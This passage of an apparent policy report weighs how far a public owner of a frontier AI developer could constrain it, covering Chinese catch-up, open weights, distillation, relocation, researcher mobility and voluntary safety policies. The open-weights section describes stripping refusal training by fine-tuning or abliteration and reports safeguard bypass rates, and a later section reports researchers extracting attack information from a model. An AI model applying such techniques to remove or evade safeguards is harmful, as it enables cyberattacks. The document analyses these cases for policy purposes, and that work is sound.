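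The improvement was quick. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had found another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, far behind the strongest models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. The overall gap may be widening, however. A week after that report, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

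### How long an owner could hold a firm back

Suppose the owned developer leads the American field, its best Chinese rival is six months behind, and the rival keeps its present pace. If the owner halts the firm's progress altogether, the rival draws level after six months. If the owner slows the firm to a fraction r of its former speed, the rival gains 1 − r months of progress every month, and draws level after

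6/(1 − r) months

A firm at half speed stays ahead for a year, and one at three-quarters speed for two years.

A fixed delay before each release shortens the firm's lead much less than a pause in training does. If the firm tests every model for a month but keeps training its successor, customers get each model a month later, and the firm's lead in released models falls from six months to five and stays there. A public owner can therefore require a month of testing before every release indefinitely, but it can stop training for only about half a year before a Chinese developer catches up.

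An American rival could overtake a publicly owned developer much sooner. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both appeared in April 2026, and UK AISI says they brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. If a public owner had delayed one of them by a few weeks, the other developer would have taken the lead.

Even a few months' delay can be useful if other people use the time to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The defenders had about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. An owner that holds back a dangerous model gets more from the delay if it also arranges this kind of work.

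Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries gain little by giving up safety rules for speed, because rivals erase any advantage within months. But this fast catch-up also limits what restraint at one firm can achieve, since a rival will soon build whatever that firm holds back. Abiri's argument is strongest for safeguards that delay a developer by a few weeks, and weaker for a long pause, which can give up its lead entirely.

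### Why nobody can recall published weights

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, so staff can watch for misuse, screen requests with separate software, ban a customer, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. These measures depend on controlling access to the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses that control, because others can then run copies on machines it cannot monitor.

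The safeguard that remains when someone downloads a model's weights is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can remove the refusals through further training or through abliteration, which finds the direction in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and deletes it. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars of compute.

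Many attackers would not need to go that far. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again. Z.ai did delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

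Published models also spread through other products. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the sharing site Hugging Face. Users can rename a derivative and build it into software without disclosing where it came from, so a government that banned the original would have trouble finding its derivatives.

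Low prices make these models an easy substitute when an owned firm restricts its product. In UK AISI's tests, one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies, from start-ups to the Fortune 500, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and good enough.

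There is still little evidence of serious harm. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, as relayed by Blanco, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by early October, more than a month after its release. But attackers may not leave signs of which model they used, and a month is a short time. The House Homeland Security Committee cites press reports that an intruder who breached several large South Korean banks that autumn used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

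Stopping its own firm from publishing weights may be one of a public owner's most valuable powers, because publication is the only release decision that nobody can reverse. But blocking publication deprives users of some benefits, since open weights let hospitals or banks keep their data in-house and let outside researchers study how a model works.

### How an owned firm's products can train its rivals

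A rival can copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the rival's model can learn the method as well as the result. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use is contentious.

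In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and reached blocked services through resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

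The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that Beijing probably knew about it. Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The original version of R1 came out that January, so neither model can have helped to train it. The error does not disprove the wider accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

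The House Homeland Security Committee likewise found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity executive quoted by Just Security, makes the weaker claim that distillation is "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, China's embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

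An owner can hold a firm back for longer before a rival catches up if the rival relies more on distillation. Suppose a share d of the Chinese rival's progress depends on access to the leader's newest models. If the owner halts the leader and withholds those models, the rival slows to 1 − d of its old pace and needs 6/(1 − d) months to catch up. That is six months if distillation contributes nothing, a year if it accounts for half of the rival's progress, and two years if it accounts for three-quarters. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a related argument, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that distilled abilities may not last as detection improves.

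The calculation works only if the rival has no other source, and under partial ownership the rival usually has several. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale in the same month, and NSA, CISA and FBI report that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Nobody has shown how much this helped GLM-5.3, but the case shows how restraint at one American firm can fail while another sells a model of similar strength. The agencies therefore ask developers and cloud companies to share information about suspicious accounts, and advise developers to slightly alter the answers they give suspected distillers so that the data is less useful.

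Distillation can also separate a model's abilities from its safeguards. A rival that trains on the answers of an owned firm's model does not get the screening software on the firm's servers, and it can delete refusals before training. A safety standard for an owned firm should therefore cover who can buy access, how much they can use and whether they can see the model's reasoning. These controls cause some inconvenience for honest customers, who may have to prove who they are, and distillers will prefer whichever American developer checks least.

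### Whether a frontier company could leave the United States

Companies that dislike a rule sometimes threaten to leave. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive suggested it might leave the European Union if the bloc's AI rules were too strict. That would have meant giving up a market, whereas leaving the United States would mean moving the company itself. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the government could stop such a move and probably would.

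To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, money, staff and intellectual property. Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and taking them out of the country counts as an export even without a sale. The president can tighten these rules without Congress. Smugglers tend to move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions, most of them in data centres that the government could easily watch.

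The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to freeze assets and block transactions involving foreign interests if he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The company could then lose its American investors and bank accounts, along with access to any foreign bank that wants to do business in the United States. If it abandoned its American chips and started again overseas, Washington could press chipmakers not to supply it. The export controls that kept Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June show that the government is willing to restrict models as well as hardware.

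The remaining step is political. Redwood Research expects a developer's departure to dominate the news for weeks and alarm officials who regard American leadership in AI as a matter of national security. It also notes that blocking a departure is legally easier than nationalising the company, because a president cannot seize private property without Congress. A government might therefore be able to stop every developer from leaving long before it owned any of them.

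One objection is that Washington has recently been lenient about selling AI chips abroad. Redwood Research replies that those sales bring profits, jobs and taxes to the United States, while a developer's departure would take them away. This reply is convincing for a sudden exit, but less so for a company that builds a few more data centres overseas each year, since no single step looks like leaving. The essay cites a Biden-era rule that would have kept at least half of a company's compute in the country, but the government has since withdrawn it.

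#### Founders who start again abroad

A founder can resign and start a new company in Paris or Singapore without exporting any chips. Redwood Research accepts that individuals can leave with their own money, but doubts that their knowledge would be enough to compete without their old firm's code, models and hardware.

The record so far supports this for the very top of the field. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and it has become one of Europe's leading developers. But every model to lead Epoch AI's index since then has come from the United States. A new firm would also need chips, and if it rented them from an American cloud company, the US government would regain some of its influence.

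Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier without much American capital. Private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web. The Chinese developers have state funds, subsidised compute and a large home market, which few new firms elsewhere could match. A wealthy Gulf government might offer founders similar support. They could then build a capable competitor, though they would probably start well behind the company they had left.

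A company's relocation threatens a public owner less than it does a regulator. The owner's standard moves with the company, and directors the owner elected are unlikely to approve a move meant to escape that standard. A developer the owner does not control could move without its approval, but the standard never bound that developer. The federal government could use its export powers against such a move. A fund belonging to a single American state would have no such powers and could not stop a company from moving to another state.

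### China's draft export controls

In October 2026, China drafted export controls on AI that would exempt technology already public through open-source releases. The exemption is there partly because China, like the United States, cannot recall a published model. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model from spreading has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

The Chinese government has reasons to allow most releases. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a state policy of building an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which frequent bans on releases would undermine. But the committee also notes reports that the government has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Export controls can bind every developer in a country, including those in which the state owns no shares. An American public owner would benefit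 from strict Chinese controls on dangerous models, but it has no say in how strict they will be.

### The tightest limit on an owner

Open-weight publication is the most serious of these limits for a public owner. Relocation is the least serious, because the federal government can probably block a frontier company's departure and founders who leave must rebuild much of what they had. Foreign competition limits how long an owner can stop a firm's progress, but it allows a month of testing before each release. A foreign company that keeps its model closed can still repair it, ban a dangerous user or join an agreement between governments.

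Once someone publishes a dangerous model, none of those remedies works on the copies. For hacking, an American owner should assume that an ability it holds back today will be available without reliable safeguards in roughly four to seven months. That assumption is less certain for other dangers, because UK AISI's estimate covers only hacking. If only the leading developers can build the most dangerous systems, the owner's main problem will be the American rival a few weeks behind.

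## Researchers who move between constrained and unconstrained developers

An American rival a few weeks behind a developer under public ownership can partly catch up by hiring that developer's staff. A researcher who dislikes the owner's rules can resign and join a nearby competitor.

The owner's rules change how attractive a job is to researchers. A pay cap lowers their income, a ban on publishing stops them from building a reputation, secrecy rules cut them off from colleagues elsewhere, and limits on permitted research may end the project a researcher joined to work on. Suppose a researcher earns $1.5 million a year at an owned developer and could earn the same at a rival. If the owner caps pay at $1 million, the researcher will stay only if familiar colleagues, the company's mission and the trouble of moving outweigh the loss of $500,000 a year. The same rule will drive out some researchers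 and not others. A freeze on training larger models matters most to those who want to train them, and a rival not covered by the freeze would gladly hire them.

Researchers who leave a developer take tacit knowledge with them, which is skill that comes from experience and is hard to write down. In AI, this includes knowing which training methods fail at large scale and which experiments are not worth running. Firms that recruit engineers from knowledge-rich competitors gain access to those competitors' know-how, an effect that *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) calls "learning by hiring".

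When a researcher moves to a rival, the owned developer loses the person's labour but may keep the know-how through colleagues who stay. The rival gains that know-how too, whereas a customer who switches only moves sales from one firm to the other. Leakage through hiring can therefore exceed 100%, leaving the industry as a whole more capable than before.

### Evidence from other industries

The best-known argument that mobility spreads know-how comes from Gilson (1999), *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, which compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology corridor outside Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, contracts in which employees promise not to join or start a competitor for a period after leaving. California has refused to enforce them since the 1870s. Gilson argued that this legal accident made job-hopping normal in Silicon Valley,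 so knowledge spread and its firms outgrew those around Boston. But the two regions differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the law.

Michigan provided a better test in 1985, when its legislature repealed several antitrust statutes, apparently without noticing that one of them contained the state's ban on non-competes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who, before the repeal, had worked in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. It counted a move whenever an inventor's successive patents belonged to different employers, then compared the trend in moves in Michigan with the trend in the other ten states.

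*Non-compete Agreements*, by Marx and Fleming, reports that mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states. The 2008 draft put the fall at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Inventors with highly specialised skills were twice as likely to stay with their employer after the change. Most frontier AI researchers are specialists of this kind, because the jobs that best use their skills are at competitors.

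Stem-cell research is a closer parallel than the Michigan study because a public owner's restrictions would make staying less attractive rather than make leaving harder. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research. Some states added restrictions, while California voters approved $3 billion for the research. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed 365 stem-cell scientists and 1,029 other biomedical researchers. Among heads of research groups, 34% of the stem-cell scientists expected to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. Stem-cell scientists in restrictive states rated their likelihood of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after Levine adjusted for age, tenure and other differences.

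These were intentions, and only 35% of the stem-cell scientists gave usable answers. Publication records suggest that the laws had a much smaller effect on actual moves, partly because most of the scientists already worked in supportive states. But moving is easier in AI. A biologist who wanted to escape a state's law had to move both home and laboratory, while several frontier developers have offices in the San Francisco area, so a researcher there can change employers without moving home.

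There is less evidence on pay caps. China cut the pay of top executives at its central state-owned companies in 2015, and the US government limited executive pay at banks it rescued after the 2008 crash, but neither policy targeted research staff. Leading AI researchers often have several job offers, whereas executives may have few equivalent jobs available, so a publicly owned AI developer would probably lose more staff to a cap than a bank did.

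### Who is gaining AI researchers

Anthropic has gained the most from recent moves. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that Anthropic had kept 80% of its recent hires. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and at Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025). Some of this imbalance may be because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more people to lose.

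Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported them in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Developer | Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
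| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in mid-2026 | 27% |
| Meta | – | 3 in 2025 | – |

The number of hires per departure is a poor measure of discontent because it depends heavily on growth. A firm that loses 10% of its staff in a year makes 11 hires per departure if it doubles in size, but only two if it grows by 10%. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to 2 in 2026, and slower hiring could explain much of the drop.

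Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. If a public owner had controlled only DeepMind, at least 60% of those leaving would have gone to frontier developers it did not control. If it had also controlled Anthropic, 35% would still have gone to Meta or OpenAI. Wider ownership therefore reduces leakage through hiring, as it does leakage through sales.

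Researchers also leave in groups. The group leaders in Levine's survey most often said the strength of their collaborators decided a move. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. In August, DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. A public owner that loses one respected scientist may lose much of a team, possibly to a company founded after the owner bought its shares.

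Top AI researchers earn far more than most governments could defend to voters. In August 2026, the Chinese technology site IT168 relayed reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, and of stock awards averaging about $1.5 million at OpenAI. Some of these figures are inflated, according to the site, and Meta's chief technology officer has denied reports of $100 million signing bonuses. But even $1.5 million would be awkward for a minister to approve.

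Chinese developers are less likely than American ones to hire researchers away from constrained developers. Fortune (2026) noted that they do not compete for the same pool of talent. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* similarly found that, among American stem-cell scientists, China appealed mainly to those in the Chinese diaspora. This restricts Chinese recruitment less in AI, because American laboratories employ many researchers born in China.

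### Leaving a strict firm and leaving a lax one

DeepMind is the closest AI example of a developer that may have lost people by tightening its rules. By April 2025 it had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, to stop competitors from benefiting. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the loss of talent coincided with these rules. This is weak evidence that the rules caused the departures, because Google was also reorganising the laboratory around its Gemini products and rivals were offering large sums in cash and stock.

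Some of the complaints were about commercial pressure rather than restraint. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory "were asked to build products for Google". A public owner that could wait longer for profits might keep such people by protecting open-ended research, even while restricting what the firm released.

Other researchers leave because they think their employer is too careless. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon and joined Anthropic in August, according to IT168. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI several years earlier, partly over safety.

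Such moves strengthen a careful developer at a lax one's expense, so an owner-imposed standard could attract talented people as well as repel them. But nobody has a reliable count of safety-motivated departures, and most people have several reasons for changing jobs. Anthropic's staff also held shares that were expected to rise in value when the company went public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Anthropic's hiring record shows that a developer can stress safety and still recruit well, but not that safety is the main attraction.

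The lax developer also loses people who might have restrained it. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion inside their own companies. Suppose 20 of a firm's 100 researchers would publicly oppose a dangerous release. If half of them move to a publicly owned developer, that developer gains ten careful researchers, but only ten remain to oppose the old firm's next dangerous release. A public owner that recruits from a careless rival should consider this loss of opposition, especially if the rival is close to releasing something dangerous.

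### Ways to keep researchers, and what they cost

Deferred pay makes leaving expensive. If a researcher is due $4 million in shares, paid in equal parts over four years, and leaves after one year, they lose $3 million. A rich rival can replace that sum, so deferral raises the cost of poaching without preventing it. Deferred shares also give staff a stake in the share price, and so a reason to oppose delaying a release.

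Non-competes are stronger, but a public owner could not enforce them in California, where they would matter most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Britain allows them, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some British staff to paid non-competes of up to a year.

Non-competes have drawbacks for workers and the wider economy. Tech workers in California would earn 2.5% to 3.5% less if the state enforced non-competes as Florida does, according to the University of Michigan's *Locked in*. In interviews with 52 speech-recognition inventors, a quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry, though no former employer had sued them. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) found that stricter enforcement increased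 firms' research spending but reduced the number of patents, partly because knowledge spread less.

Non-competes slow the spread of dangerous know-how, as a safety-minded owner wants. But they also slow the spread of safety methods, and they would keep people like Leike at developers they consider careless. If an owner imposed them only on its own firm, it would have trouble recruiting. In Michigan, non-competes drove inventors to states that did not enforce them, and Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found the effect strongest among inventors whose work had the most impact.

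A short period of paid leave would avoid some of these problems. AI know-how ages quickly, so six months away from work could remove much of its value to a rival. If 100 researchers earning $2 million a year left annually, six months' pay for each would cost $100 million, which a large developer could afford. In California the leave would have to be voluntary, for example a paid notice period that staff could decline. A rival could offer more to anyone willing to start at once.

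Offering researchers more freedom may cost an owned developer less than offering them more money. Top researchers say they care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to choose their technical approach, according to Axios. An owned developer could guarantee computing time for safety research and let staff publish the results, while keeping secret the methods that mainly make a model more powerful. The two kinds of work are hard to separate, because a technique that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too, and publishing it helps every competitor.

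Trade-secret law lets people change employers but forbids them to take confidential information. It applies in California, where Apple has gone to court and accuses OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, of extracting secrets from job candidates. The law works best against copying files, because an employer can rarely tell whether someone is using a training method from memory. Marx and Fleming point out the same problem with non-disclosure agreements. Some courts have therefore blocked moves on the grounds that the employee would inevitably disclose secrets. Gilson warned that this doctrine could let judges impose non-competes through trade-secret law, and a California appeals court rejected it in 2002.

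### When AI does more of the research

Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, in July 2026 and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Axios found that some researchers expect such automation to erode their bargaining power and want to secure their money first. This may lead more researchers to change employers in the short term, as they accept large offers.

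Departures should slow an owned developer less over time, as research becomes more automated. Suppose a laboratory's progress is proportional to H^a × C^(1 − a), where H is the number of human researchers, C is the computing power available for research, and a measures how much the work depends on people. If a is 0.5, losing a fifth of the researchers cuts progress by about 11%. If automation lowers a to 0.1, the same loss cuts it by about 2%. A rival that hires the departing researchers would then also gain little from their labour.

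However, what these researchers know could become more valuable. A researcher might remember one idea that makes automated research much more efficient, and a rival with plenty of chips could use it within days. Distilling a released model would not necessarily reveal that idea. A public owner would then have more reason to limit who knows the most important methods, and less reason to worry about how many people leave.

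Automation also weakens employees' influence over safety. A careless developer that depends on a few hundred specialists has to take their threats to resign seriously only until it can continue without them. Safety-minded researchers have more power to obtain binding commitments from their employers now than they are likely to have later.

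## Constrained AI developers as safety leaders or weakened competitors

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition for staff can also push other companies towards safer practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic, which he runs, because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the firms they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those firms "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice.

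He calls the wider process a "race to the top", in which a company adds a precaution because a rival has shown that it works and that recruits, customers or journalists care about it, rather than dropping one because rivals do without it. Companies can also adopt safety methods that a competitor publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk can help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

Amodei thinks the leading company exerts the strongest pull, though companies further back still exert some. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. A public owner that slows its firm may therefore ease the pressure on rivals to hurry, as in some of the race models, but it also weakens the firm's power to set an example.

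Amodei has an interest in this argument because it justifies Anthropic's decision to build frontier AI at all, and he published it in the month the company listed its shares. In his account of recruiting, he does not name the practices or the companies that adopted them. Anthropic has successfully hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which makes his account plausible but does not show that either company changed its conduct as a result. The spread of written safety policies is easier to check.

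### How safety policies spread after 2023

A frontier safety policy is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version three months later, on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its own after eight months, on 17 May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for the race to the top and says both companies followed "within a few months", which describes OpenAI's timing better than Google DeepMind's.

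According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's by March 2026. But Anthropic's example was not the only cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered 12 policies by December 2025, up from three in its first edition in August 2024. Most of the companies that followed Anthropic therefore acted after the Seoul promise, and only 12 companies had published a policy, compared with the 20 that had promised one.

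Some companies adopted safety policies without copying the most demanding parts, so a rival that publishes a policy has not necessarily promised to halt a release or development. METR found that all twelve policies describe safeguards for releasing a model, but only nine include conditions for halting a release and eight include conditions for halting development. Seven include a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

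Anthropic reports that several companies have also built classifiers similar to its own, which are programs that screen for requests about biological weapons. It also says that the principles behind the voluntary policies informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Influence on law is the most durable spillover a public owner could hope for, because a law still binds a rival that has lost interest in matching the leader.

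A developer that leads on safety can also follow others. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies sometimes "do something great and we follow them". An owned developer can help spread good practices that it didn't invent.

### What companies later withdrew

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a new model needed that protection. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards against weapons misuse and the theft of a model's parameters. In the same version, Anthropic narrowed the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. The company first put ASL-3 into effect that month. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its broader promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable.

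The company's explanation closely resembles the case against partial ownership. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by the most capable states appears only among the recommendations.

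Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast". He also pointed out that the policy had always allowed for changes if other developers did not make similar commitments. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

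Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but concluded that honesty about a company's limits is better than a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described a similar reaction among outsiders in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

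OpenAI had already narrowed its policy in April 2025 by moving the risk of mass persuasion out of its main testing framework. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. Critics also objected to a new clause about competitors in the same update.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A competitor clause lets a developer change its safeguards in response to another company's conduct. Anthropic's original policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI announced its own clause six months later in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*: if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The timing suggests that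 exceptions can spread between companies much as safeguards do, though it does not prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the detailed conditions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework remained the basis for its handling of the most serious risks. It was still applying the framework that August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its coming model Astra. The rules for accepting risk in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) take other companies' models into account but have no separate competitor clause.

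| Policy | What a rival's conduct changes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The company may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer". |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | If similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". | This is one consideration among several, and applies to misuse. |
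| Anthropic, July 2026 | With a clear lead, the company will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety. | The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, the company will match them, and delay if necessary. | It needs strong evidence about all of these rivals. |
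| Anthropic, July 2026 | If one rival has a better safeguard, the company will make a "significant effort" to match it. | The cost must be comparable, and the company does not promise a delay. |

OpenAI's clause means that one careless developer can lead OpenAI to lower its own standards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than its rival. The condition on overall risk would prevent much of that drop if the rival's model had few users, but would limit it less if the model was already widely used. OpenAI's framework also lists the risk from other companies' models among the factors it ordinarily considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's carelessness can influence a decision even if OpenAI never formally invokes the clause.

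Google DeepMind explains its position by saying that some protections work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". An earlier version also said that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's promise to match a single rival is the most useful to a public owner. An owner that controlled OpenAI could develop a better safeguard, show that it works and publish what it costs. Anthropic would then be committed to trying to match it, even if Google and Meta did nothing. The owner could not get Anthropic to delay this way, because Anthropic promises to delay only if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards or if it has a clear lead.

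These promises are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A public owner could make its own firm's promises more binding by putting them in the company's charter, but it could not do the same for a competitor's promises.

### Three cases of restraint in 2026

Three disputes in 2026 put pressure on one developer while its competitors kept working.

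#### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon wanted to use AI products "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic had sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

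According to Fortune, Anthropic lost two-thirds or more of the Pentagon's AI work. OpenAI is the most likely to have gained, because it had its own Pentagon agreement by March, but it is less certain how the Pentagon divided that work among suppliers. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI over the agreement and later joined Anthropic, so Anthropic's limits may have helped it recruit even though they lost it a customer.

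A leakage rate would include only the autonomous weapons or surveillance work that moved to other suppliers. The share of work lost is a broader measure, since much of that work may have been ordinary programming or analysis that Anthropic was willing to do. The leakage rate could be close to 100% if a competitor accepted everything Anthropic turned down, or zero if the Pentagon did not pursue those uses.

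#### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards that blocked some hacking and biology requests. Amazon researchers then used it to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the dispute. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone.

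The government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers the next day, with extra safeguards that sent some requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Users complained that the safeguards blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks, so some of the commercial cost probably continued after the suspension ended.

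The order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so customers could easily switch to it. Anthropic said that the same method of bypassing safeguards could draw similar abilities out of that model. If so, the order moved some dangerous use to a competitor without removing those abilities from the market. But Anthropic was defending its product when it said this, and it kept selling Opus 4.8, which gave customers a reason to stay.

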